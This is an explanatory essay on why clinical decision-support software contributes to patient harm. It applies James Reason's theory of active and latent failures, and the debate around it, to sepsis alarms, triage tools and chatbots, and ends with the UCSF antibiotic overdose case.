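# Human factors and the causes of adverse events in clinical decision support and automation

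## Adverse events, human error and clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, rankings, diagnoses or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to stop dangerous prescriptions, find patients who are getting worse and decide which patient a doctor sees first. Sometimes the software is wrong, a clinician follows it, and the patient is harmed. Researchers in two fields ask why the clinician did not notice the error and also look for earlier causes. One field is the study of accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where the British psychologist James Reason did his best-known work. The other is human factors, the study of how people work with their tools and in their surroundings.

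### Harm in hospital

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care, or by the lack of it, rather than by the illness. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, describes a case from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, an early survey of hospital records. A middle-aged man had rectal bleeding. His physician examined only the lower part of the bowel, found nothing, and reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, a hospital found colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers thought that a proper investigation might have found the cancer while it was still curable. Software that ranks patients by urgency can cause harm in the same way, by delaying a patient's care.

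An adverse event can happen without an error. Another patient in the same survey had a stroke during an X-ray examination of his heart arteries, although he needed the examination and his doctors carried it out properly. Errors also do not always lead to adverse events. In PSNet's example of a near miss, a nurse hands a man's pills to the other patient in the room, who sees that they are not his and says so. Some organisations define near misses more narrowly. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a definition from the US military health system, limits the term to events that never reached the patient. If the roommate had swallowed the pills and felt nothing, that would count as a "no-harm event".

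*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) gives a good recent estimate of how common harm is in hospitals. Nurses and then physicians reviewed the records of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, a preventable one in 6.8%, and a serious preventable one in 1.0%. Drugs, which are the focus of much decision support, accounted for 39% of all the events, more than any other cause.

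The figure for preventable harm is the less reliable of the two. According to PSNet, even trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place, and what counts as preventable changes as clinicians learn to prevent more harm. Relying on hospitals' own reports would be worse, though. The inspector general of the US health department looked for known cases of harm among Medicare patients in hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems and found that half were missing, often because staff had not thought of the event as harm (HHS OIG, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*).

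### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason's interest in error began in the early 1970s, when a noisy cat demanded its dinner while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir, quotes the definition he eventually settled on, which is that an error is an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal and the failure is not due to chance. A pedestrian knocked down by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has made no error.

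This definition implies that people can go wrong either by carrying out a good plan badly or by carrying out a bad plan, even perfectly.

Slips and lapses are failures of execution. *To Err is Human* (2000), a report by the US Institute of Medicine, gives the example of a slip in which a physician means to write 1 mg and writes 10 mg. A lapse is a failure of memory and can't be seen as it happens, as when a nurse intends to give a drug at noon, forgets, and gives it late. Both happen mostly during routine work that people can do without thinking. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled, which means that experience does not protect against it. A slip can result in anything from embarrassment to death, depending mostly on where it happens.

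In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) gives the example of a general practitioner who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. The doctor has applied a rule that is nearly always right. Other mistakes come from not knowing the rule, as when a junior doctor gives a standard antibiotic dose to a patient who needs a smaller one because their kidneys are failing. Mistakes are harder to catch than slips because everything seems to be going to plan for the person making them.

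Violations are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, usually made to get the work done and seldom intended to cause harm. One example comes from barcode checking of drugs, in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug packet, and the computer compares both with the prescription. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals through 5,793 drug administrations. In 62.7% of them the nurse departed from the procedure at least once, most often by steps such as not scanning at all. The paper calls these departures "workarounds". Reason would probably call them "violations", but the milder word is sometimes fairer because in some cases the patient had no wristband to scan. The odds of a workaround were between five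 and six times as high where each nurse had six or more patients as where each had five or fewer, although the margin of error runs from about three to eleven. The nurses knew they were being watched, though not exactly why, so the everyday rate could well be higher.

The type of error matters because software that catches one type can miss another. A program that checks doses will probably catch the tenfold slip, and it may also catch the junior doctor's error if it has the patient's kidney results. It will not help the child with meningitis who is being treated for flu, because the dose is normal. A barcode check protects patients only when nurses scan the barcode.

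All these are failures by people in direct contact with the patient. Reason calls them active failures and distinguishes them from latent conditions, which earlier decisions about design, purchasing and management leave in a system.

### What the software does and what it leaves to the clinician

Decision support is loosely defined. *Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign* (Karsh, 2009), a paper for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counts even an electronic order form with a fixed list of doses as decision support, because the list influences which dose is chosen. Five forms are most relevant here.

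Drug alerts are the most familiar form of clinical decision support. When a doctor enters a prescription, the program compares it with the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and the usual dose range, and displays a warning if something clashes. It takes the diagnosis and the doctor's reason for treating as given. According to Karsh, the clinician still has to notice the alert, work out whether it matters for this patient, decide what to do, do it, and then check that it worked. Clinicians may miss a correct warning, or fail to see that it matters, if it looks like twenty others or arrives at the wrong point in their work.

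A risk score combines pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and perhaps age or past illnesses into one number. It estimates how likely the patient is to deteriorate or to develop a particular condition, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program notifies a nurse or doctor. The score does not identify the cause or the right treatment, so they must go to the bedside, find out what is wrong and decide how to treat it. People also set the threshold, generally months earlier in an office.

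Scan prioritisation software changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. For example, a program may check each new head scan for signs of bleeding and move suspicious ones to the top of the list. The radiologist usually still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, but each scan that moves up makes others wait longer.

Diagnostic aids come closer to making the clinical judgement. They may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, name a heart rhythm, or list diseases that fit a set of symptoms. The clinician has to weigh that suggestion against information the program did not have, such as the patient's history or an older scan, and decide whether to test further or treat. It matters whether the clinician forms an opinion before or after seeing the program's suggestion.

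Chatbots are the newest form of clinical decision support and the least restricted, since they will answer almost any medical question in fluent prose. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to generate text. The clinician decides what to tell the chatbot about the patient, and leaving out a detail can change the answer. The clinician then has to judge a reply that may not give a probability or show which sentence is least reliable. Patients use chatbots too, and a clinician may never see the exchange. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is using it as a triage tool, which is software that decides or advises on how urgently a patient or a scan needs attention.

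### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

A tool that flags patients who may have a condition can miss someone who has it or raise a false alarm about someone who doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence is how common the condition is among the patients screened.

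Suppose that a hospital runs an imaginary sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients. Prevalence is 5%, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, about one in three, even though the tool is 90% accurate. This is because there are so many healthy patients that a tenth of them outnumber all the sick ones. If the hospital moves the same tool to a ward where only 1% of patients have sepsis, then of every 1,000 patients it will flag 9 of the 10 who are sick and 99 of the 990 who are not. Now only one alarm in twelve is real, although the software is the same. This is one reason why a tool that did well in one hospital can do worse in the next.

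In the "No alarm" row, the system is right about 855 of 860 patients (99.4%) and misses the other five. A nurse who checked all 860 to find those five would nearly always find nothing, and it would be hard to blame her for stopping.

The hospital can lower the threshold to catch more of the five patients the alarm misses. If sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 80%, the alarm finds 48 patients with sepsis instead of 45, but false alarms double from 95 to 190. Whether finding three more patients justifies 95 more false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does and what the staff would otherwise have done with the time. It also depends on how they respond to the next alarm, since, as Reason points out, false alarms reduce people's trust in a warning system.

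Another limitation of the table is that it describes the software alone, while the patient's outcome depends on the software and the clinician together. If the nurses would have spotted the same 45 patients anyway, the alarm has only added work. It has done harm if the nurses would have spotted the other five but now don't look because no alarm sounded, even though its sensitivity is unchanged.

### Human factors

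Human factors is the discipline that studies such combinations. Its researchers examine the tools people use, the places they work in and the way the work is organised, and try to fit these to what people can reliably do. They reconstruct incidents and observe people at work, with the noise, time pressure and missing information that a laboratory would normally remove. *To Err is Human* cites an analysis of anaesthesia that found human error in 82% of preventable incidents. The recommendations included training, as well as standardising the shape of the knobs on the equipment and the direction in which they turn.

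The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) describes an elderly patient who received far too much potassium. The doctor had typed a limit on the amount into a comment box, which the ordering program was not designed to process. One field was labeled "Total Volume", and she may well have thought it meant the total the patient would receive, when it meant the size of the drip bag. The nurse missed or misread the comment, and a second doctor, unaware of the first order, prescribed more. The program's code had no fault. The report concludes that the distinction between "human error" and "computer error" is misleading, and this case is hard to classify as one or the other.

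*To Err is Human* notes that automation also turns people who used to carry out a task into supervisors of a machine that does it, who wait for rare failures and get less practice at the skill they will need when one occurs. They may also fall into automation bias, relying on the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. A hospital that buys a tool to remove one kind of error therefore needs to know how accurate the tool is, and also which errors it removes, which remain and which it introduces.

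## Reason's theory of active and latent failures

Reason's theory connects the people who make the last errors before an accident with the designers and managers who made those errors likely, sometimes years earlier. In the potassium overdose, the doctors and nurse made the last errors, but they had not designed the ordering program.

### Two kinds of failure

Reason (1990) drew on a series of 1980s disasters in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*: the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at Chernobyl, the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge and the fire at London's King's Cross underground station. Accident investigators usually concentrated on the operators, but the inquiries into the ferry and the fire concluded that front-line staff had inherited defects from poor design, conflicting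 goals and bad management.

Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect. Ships' crews, pilots, train drivers and control room staff commit most of them. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and get through the system's defences. People who work at a distance from the danger, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff, commit most of these. By definition, a latent failure is in the system well before anyone could recognise the start of an accident. It need not differ psychologically from an active one. A designer who types a wrong number into a table of doses has made a slip, just as a nurse might, but it may hurt nobody until a patient of a particular weight is treated.

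The ferry's crew left harbour with the bow doors open. They were understaffed and overworked, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule for the docking at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship lying nose-down. According to Reason, each factor in such an accident is necessary, but none is sufficient by itself. If the crew had shut the doors, the ship would have sailed as usual, and the staffing and schedule would not have changed.

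### Resident pathogens

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the body. In his view, accidents in well-defended systems, like cancer and heart disease, do not have single causes. He assumed that the more pathogens a system contains, the more likely some of them are to meet the trigger that completes an accident. He also assumed that complex and opaque systems contain more pathogens, though simple systems need fewer to fail because they have fewer defences. Finally, he assumed that people in higher positions in an organisation have more opportunity to create pathogens.

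Reason assumed that nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but that someone with enough access and knowledge can look for latent failures beforehand. He therefore thought safety specialists would do better to look for these than to try to prevent active failures, where they had focused most of their effort.

Reason acknowledged that the resident pathogen metaphor was far from a workable theory and that its terms were "unacceptably vague". Counting pathogens is a particular problem because some are more dangerous than others. For example, a hospital with one disastrous alarm threshold may be at greater risk than one with ten untidy protocols.

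### From the boardroom to the bedside

To make the metaphor more usable, Reason described how a healthy organisation works. He divided it into five elements of production, with help from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. The table applies these elements to an imaginary hospital with a sepsis alarm.

| Element | What it covers | The imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Designers and senior executives, who set goals and divide up money, equipment, people and time | The board buys an alarm that did well elsewhere and pays for no local test |
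| Line management | The departments that carry out those decisions | The IT department sets a high threshold to keep alarms down, and the training covers only which buttons to press |
| Preconditions | Suitable equipment and a skilled, alert, knowledgeable workforce | Nurses are short of time and believe that the alarm catches nearly every case |
| Productive activities | What people and machines actually do | A nurse sees no alarm and puts off checking a confused patient |
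| Defences | Safeguards against foreseeable harm | A doctor's evening round might find the patient, but the doctor starts with those the alarm has flagged |

None of the people in the table is reckless. Reason thought that even the best-run organisations make many decisions that later prove wrong, and that detecting and recovering from the consequences matters more than preventing every bad decision.

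Reason also explained why such decisions tend to favour production over safety. Spending on output brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, while spending on safety mostly brings an absence of accidents, which is hard to see and partly due to luck. For example, a hospital that buys a triage tool may notice shorter waits within weeks but never learn that a patient died after the tool wrongly ranked them as low risk and they went home.

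Reason used a distinction between types and tokens that comes from philosophy and that the psychologist Patrick Hudson had first applied to accidents. A type is a general kind of failure and a token is one instance of it. For example, deficient training is a type whose tokens include staff who do not understand the system and staff who do not recognise a hazard. Each token can lead to many unsafe acts. Correcting the type could remove a class of tokens. Reason called the opposite policy, preventing the last unsafe act from happening again, "tokenism". He considered it futile because the next unsafe act will probably look different.

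The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *Medical Devices*, an account by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson. After an accident in Hamilton, the engineers blamed a passing fault in a microswitch, although they could neither reproduce the fault nor find anything wrong with the switch. They then corrected software flaws one by one as they found them, which in Reason's terms was removing tokens, and *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that this did not solve the safety problem.

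### The nuclear industry's figures

In his 1990 paper, Reason supports the argument with one set of numbers. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events at power plants and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%. Reason added these up and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made. He also concluded that operators had initiated only about 8%, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions.

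Reason did not show how he reached 8%, but he seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the institute's human performance problems (16% of 52% is 8.3%). That estimate is low, because another 18% of the human problems were lack of knowledge or training and 6% were miscommunication, and some of those must have involved an operator doing the wrong thing. Counting all three groups as operator failures would give about 21%. This is still a minority, so his conclusion holds, but the size of the minority depends on whether an untrained operator's error counts as an operator failure.

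The causes reported in emergency departments differ greatly from those in the nuclear data. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports 845 root causes for 522 events, and classes 60% of the causes as human, 25% as organisational and 11% as technical. Half of the events had only one root cause. The difference from the nuclear figures is, if anything, larger than these percentages suggest, because the largest group of "human" problems in the nuclear data, at 43%, was deficient procedures or documentation, and the hospital scheme can class poor protocols as organisational.

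Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Nearly half of the causes in the hospital study lay outside the emergency department, such as in the laboratory or radiology, so "human" did not always mean the nurse or doctor at the bedside. A nuclear plant also has more safeguards than a ward, so a single error there rarely becomes a significant event. Hospital investigators may also stop looking sooner. In *Experience feedback committees*, a study of root cause analysis in hospital departments, only 21 of 91 reports searched all seven areas of latent factors that the method required. Even so, the hospital figures are a reason not to assume that every mishap on a ward stems from management decisions made long before. Reason himself made the claim about accidents in complex, well-defended systems.

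### The Swiss cheese diagram

Larouzee and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020) reconstructs how the Swiss cheese picture developed, partly from conversations with Reason and Wreathall. One evening in 1987, Wreathall was staying with Reason, who was struggling with his book *Human Error*. In a pub, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the practice in nuclear engineering of placing several safeguards one behind another. In the early 1990s Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigators, suggested comparing the planes to slices of Swiss cheese. Reason adopted the comparison for doctors, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation did.

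Reason's Swiss cheese model became famous through a three-page article in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. *Human error* describes each slice as a layer of defence. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard reach a victim. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices in this example are the convention for marking left and right on X-rays, the rule that the surgeon marks the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a check of that mark in the operating room.

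By 2000 Reason had replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions". Wreathall had advised the change because a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. For example, any threshold for a sepsis alarm will miss some patients or raise some false alarms, so whoever sets it creates a weakness even if they make the best possible choice. The newer term is fairer to managers, but it makes the theory harder to test because an investigator can count any earlier decision, even a sensible one, as a latent condition.

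Latent conditions do harm in two ways. They can create workplaces that provoke errors, through time pressure, understaffing, fatigue or poor equipment. They can also leave long-lasting holes in the defences, and Reason's first example is "untrustworthy alarms and indicators". His 1990s versions of the diagram showed a separate path for this second kind of harm, because a weakness in the defences can cause a disaster without any error at the front line. The simplified 2000 version omits that path. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), a defence of the model by the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, cites the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, whose crews did nothing to cause their deaths.

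### Vincent's framework for medicine

In Reason's original theory, the system at risk was a ship or a reactor, and the list of causes did not include the patient. Vincent, Taylor-Adams and Stanhope (1998) adapted the theory for hospitals in *Framework for analysing risk and safety in clinical medicine*. They describe a surgeon who perforated a patient's bowel. Reviewers who read the medical records criticised the surgeon, but it later emerged that equipment and power problems had left the surgeon operating in near darkness.

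The framework lists seven levels at which an investigator should look for causes:

- the institutional context, such as regulation and the economy
- organisation and management
- the work environment, including staffing, workload and equipment
- the team, including supervision and communication
- the individual members of staff
- the task, including protocols and test results
- the patient

Adding the patient was an important change. Vincent and colleagues note that illness is the strongest direct predictor of a patient's outcome, and that adverse events are more likely when the patient is already seriously ill. A ferry passenger is usually well before the accident, whereas a patient with sepsis might have died even if the alarm had gone off on time, which makes it harder to tell what any failure contributed.

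The framework lists places to look for causes, but Vincent and colleagues did not claim to have shown how much each level matters. They called measuring the effect of these factors on patients the most important and most difficult problem, and wrote in 1998 that this research did not exist. Reason's scheme nonetheless became standard in parts of medicine. *To Err is Human* argued in its chapter *Why Do Errors Happen?* that even an apparently single error usually results from several factors combining, and *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* describes Reason's model as the one researchers most often use to classify the causes of prescribing errors.

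### Where a wrong algorithm belongs

Many problems with clinical software fit the theory easily. Developers usually validate a tool before selling it by testing it on the records of past patients. If those patients were younger or healthier than the ones in the hospital that buys it, nobody there knows how often the tool will be wrong. That is a latent condition, and so is a badly chosen threshold. An alarm that mostly sounds for nothing is also a latent condition, and it does harm in both of the ways Reason described, because it is a weak defence and it takes up the time of the staff who provide the other defences. A clinician who accepts wrong advice commits an active failure, usually a mistake rather than a slip.

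The algorithm's own wrong output is harder to classify as an active or latent failure, because Reason defined both as human. If the sepsis alarm gives a septic patient a low score, for example, nobody makes an error at that moment.

The score is neither an active failure nor a latent condition in Reason's terms. It affects the patient's care at once, as an active failure does, but Reason defines errors as failures of planned activity, and a program that adds up pulse and blood pressure has no plan in the sense he meant. An investigator would learn nothing by asking whether the program's error was a slip or a lapse. The score is not a latent condition because it did not exist until the patient's results came in.

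In his 1990 paper, Reason lists technical faults and unusual system conditions, alongside active failures, among the local triggers that can combine with latent failures. A wrong score from a sepsis alarm seems to belong there, although "fault" is slightly misleading, because even a good alarm misses some septic patients while working as advertised. The alarm's tendency to miss them results from choices about data, design and threshold, and has existed since the alarm was installed. The most consistent answer is therefore to treat this tendency as a latent condition and each wrong output as a local trigger. If a clinician then relies on the output, that is the active failure.

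Classification schemes differ on where they place faulty technology. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide...*, a 2023 review, counts flawed technological design as a latent failure. In Vincent's framework, an algorithm's wrong score could come under the design of equipment or the accuracy of test results. The Eindhoven classification, used in *Unplanned return presentations of older patients to the emergency department*, has a separate technical class for poor design, poor construction, defective materials and "external" technical failures beyond the organisation's control. A vendor's algorithm would not belong in that last group if the hospital's own staff had set the threshold or could have tested the tool on their own patients.

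The effect of a failure also depends on whether the tool is a defence. A drug alert is a defence, and if it fails to appear, the patient is at roughly the same risk as without it, provided that the doctor was still checking. A diagnostic aid that labels a cancer as harmless can create a new danger by leading a doctor to dismiss a correct suspicion. Many triage tools can fail in both ways. Reason wrote in 1997 that it is often very hard to distinguish the productive parts of a system from the protective ones.

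With scan prioritisation there may be no active failure. If the program overlooks a small bleed, the scan stays low on the list while others move ahead of it. The radiologist reads the scans promptly in the order the hospital requires and gets every diagnosis right, but the wait still harms the patient. An investigator who started by looking for the person who erred would find nobody, so it is worth keeping Reason's separate path, in which latent failures get through the defences without an active failure.

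Chatbots fit Reason's theory less neatly because the clinician's active failure can come before the wrong output and help to produce it, for example when the clinician leaves something out of the question. The clinician may then commit a second active failure by accepting the answer.

### Leveson and the dominoes

In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. They stood for a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident, and the injury. Leveson argues that Reason reinvented this model with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) also groups the two as "chain-of-event" models.

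Hopkins's reply depends on the difference between sufficient and necessary causes. The fall of one domino is sufficient to bring down the next. A hole in one slice does not produce a hole in the next, and when one defence fails, another usually stops the accident. Each hole is a necessary, or "but-for", cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it. Hopkins also rejects the charge that Reason ignored the organisation and the distant past, because latent conditions are almost entirely about these. Hopkins is clearly right on both points about what Reason wrote.

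Leveson also objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that real defences often are not, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He may be right that this is not the model's fault, but it matters a good deal for clinical software. A hospital may count the alarm and the nurse as two slices. If the nurse checks less because the alarm is silent, a hole in the first slice has helped to make a hole in the second, and dominoes are a reasonable picture of the failure. Multiplying the two failure rates together would then underestimate the risk.

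Leveson treats safety as a problem of control in her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She describes a hierarchy in which each level, from the regulator down to the nurse, is supposed to keep the level below within safe limits. Each controller needs a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a reasonably accurate idea of the process under control. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Control can fail because someone does not act when they should, acts when they should not, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon.

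In the sepsis example, an analyst using STAMP would ask what the nurse thinks a silent alarm means and how she could find out she was wrong. The analyst would ask the same about the manager who set the threshold, who may hear about false alarms every day but almost never about missed patients. Hopkins considers STAMP very similar to Reason's approach. Both do place the origins of accidents well above the front line, but Leveson's questions about feedback are more specific than an instruction to look for holes, and they suit cases like the potassium overdose, in which no component broke. Leveson's *Safety III* (2026) presents her approach as an extension of standard system engineering and argues that the main emphasis in every industry, including healthcare, has always been on preventing losses rather than analysing them afterwards.

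### Dekker, Hollnagel and linear causes

Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, criticises the Swiss cheese model as a prime example of what he calls the Cartesian-Newtonian view of accidents. He takes Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that every effect needs an equal cause. That would be a poor assumption about organisations, where small, ordinary events can grow into disasters. Hopkins answers that the law concerns forces and doesn't imply that causes must equal their effects. The pressure of a finger on a trigger, for example, bears no relation to the death it can cause. Reason's model doesn't assume large causes either, since most of its pathogens are banal.

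Dekker also doubts that investigators can learn much by looking back, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators are not trying to predict the future, but to find and change something that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. Hopkins is again more convincing. Larouzee and Le Coze report a more useful argument of Dekker's, that people who think of a system as a set of separate parts will check the quality of each part and neglect the whole. A hospital does this if it tests the software and trains the nurses but never studies how the nurses work with the software.

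Erik Hollnagel criticises how the Swiss cheese model combines causes. He sorts accident models into simple linear ones, such as the domino model, "complex linear" ones that add latent conditions to unsafe acts, and systemic ones in which causes and effects act on each other. He puts Swiss cheese in the second group. Larouzee and Le Coze object that it is systemic in its own way, since it covers the whole organisation up to the senior executives. They also point out that critics have focused on the 2000 diagram and ignored the others. A version that Reason published in 1995, for example, used double-headed arrows to show feedback but received almost no attention.

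Reason's theory is easier to defend than the Swiss cheese diagram that hospitals use to illustrate it. The diagram shows an arrow passing through a row of slices, but it doesn't show how each step in a sequence changes the conditions for the next. For example, false alarms lead nurses to ignore an alarm, managers raise its threshold to win back their trust, and the alarm then misses more patients.

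Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some criticism is partly commercial. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy that sold work based on these ideas, and rivals had their own models to sell. These interests may partly explain how heated the debate has been, but they don't affect who is right.

### What people see in the diagram

In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) tested whether people understand the Swiss cheese diagram. He showed it to people at a health-care quality conference and on related websites, and asked what each part stood for. He analysed the answers of the 85 who said they were very or quite familiar with it. On average, they agreed with his own interpretation on 15.3 of 23 items, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing.

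| Statement that fits Perneger's reading | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Plugging a hole makes care safer | 89.4% |
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients | 71.8% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to harm | 48.2% |
| A hole can be a latent error | 32.9% |
| Adding a slice makes care safer | 31.8% |
| An active error is one of the holes | 30.6% |
| A hole can be an unsafe act | 20.0% |

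The survey has weaknesses. The respondents volunteered, and Perneger wrote the questionnaire for this study and decided which answers were right. Respondents could tick several boxes but may have stopped at the first answer that seemed good enough. Still, most of them worked in quality management, and fewer than a third identified the active error in the diagram.

Larouzee and Le Coze regard the diagram's looseness as part of its value, because it lets engineers, managers and clinicians talk to each other without first agreeing on definitions. The looseness seems fine in a meeting, but it's a real problem for anyone who wants to add up the causes from many investigations, since one investigator may treat as a hole what another treats as an arrow. Investigators would probably disagree more about an algorithm's wrong output, which even the theory provides no direct way to classify.

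### Hindsight and the evidence from disasters

In 1990 Reason himself raised the most serious objection to his theory, which was that investigators might be able to identify pathogens only after an accident. He conceded that the theory would then fail, as had psychologists' earlier theory that certain people were prone to accidents. Researchers had found no accident-prone personality, and the people with the most accidents in one period were mostly different from those with the most in the next. To avoid the same failure, someone would have to draw up a general set of warning signs and show that they were associated with more accidents across many kinds of system.

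Ten years later Reason wrote simply that latent conditions can be identified and remedied before an adverse event. In 2006 he accepted that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific at that level. He was retreating, perhaps candidly, from the test he had set in 1990. He had also begun to worry about misuse of his theory, and suggested in 1997 that attention may have shifted too far towards causes remote from the accident. Young and colleagues warned in 2004 of a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where plain human error was the main cause.

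Hopkins defends hindsight by arguing that its value depends on its purpose. When a court must decide whether a reasonable person would have acted differently, hindsight distorts judgement because everyone knows the outcome. For prevention he considers it a virtue, since it lets investigators see what the people involved could not. This is a good answer to the complaint about blame, but it does not address Reason's own worry about whether the conditions investigators find actually make accidents more likely.

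Inquiries start from accidents. An inquiry can show in detail that a decision in an office contributed to deaths years later, which is enough to refute the idea that the last person to act is always the whole cause. But many ferries with tired crews and tight schedules did not sink. Without studying them, nobody can say how much a tired crew adds to the risk, or whether a company should spend its money on staffing or on a warning light for the doors. Disasters are also rare, a problem Reason returned to in *The Human Contribution*. Its chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes organisations that work hard to learn from the little accident data they have and do not treat the past as an infallible guide.

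Reason's 1990 paper cites a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén that compared safe companies with otherwise similar unsafe ones. Top management's concern for safety distinguished them best, followed by a good system for collecting safety information. This comparison is much closer to the evidence Reason asked for than another inquiry would be, although safe companies may also find it easier to keep good records.

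Clinical software is easier to study than ferries in one respect, because its tendency to err is a latent condition that people can measure in advance, as Reason hoped. A hospital can run a sepsis alarm silently on its own patients, compare the scores with what happened to them, and count the misses before any nurse sees an alarm. But a silent trial cannot show whether nurses will keep checking for sepsis themselves once the alarm is in use.

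## Case investigations and incident reports involving clinical software

Accident investigators can learn how clinicians responded to the software's output, but only when something went wrong and somebody noticed. One of the best known cases is a 2013 antibiotic overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, a physician there, interviewed staff who were involved and returned to the case throughout his book *The Digital Doctor*.

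### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble. He should have taken a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, but he swallowed 38½ tablets.

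Doctors can order a child's medicine as a total in milligrams or as milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the error began with a mix-up between the two. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total, but the order screen was using milligrams per kilogram, so the program multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight. The order came to one tablet for every kilogram he weighed.

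Accounts differ on why the screen used that unit. Salber writes that the screen defaulted to whichever unit the doctor had used last. According to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, milligrams per kilogram was the default for children under 40 kg. Both may be right, since the boy's weight could have set the unit for the first order, and the second could then have kept it.

A warning about the overdose appeared when the resident signed the order. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and closed it, thinking it was another of the many alerts that did not matter. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports from a talk by Wachter that the alerts did not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones.

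The order then went back to the pharmacist, who approved it. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of one chapter of the book, describes the hospital's rule that no order may go straight from a doctor's signature to a nurse. Seegert reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected to see. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and that was the number on the order.

The order then went to a $7 million robot, installed in 2010, that seals tablets in barcoded packets. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes the pharmacist's account that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because such an expensive machine was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order specified. Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician handling the tablets would almost certainly have noticed the error. That seems likely, even though a pharmacist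 had just approved the same order on a screen, because 39 tablets in your hands are harder to overlook than a wrong unit beside a familiar number.

The nurse had been at UCSF for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, according to O'Reilly's *The Nurse*. She was covering a ward she did not know, and had only given this drug as a liquid or into a vein. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets, which filled half a cup. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he may not have found the number strange.

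The patient later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling all over. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

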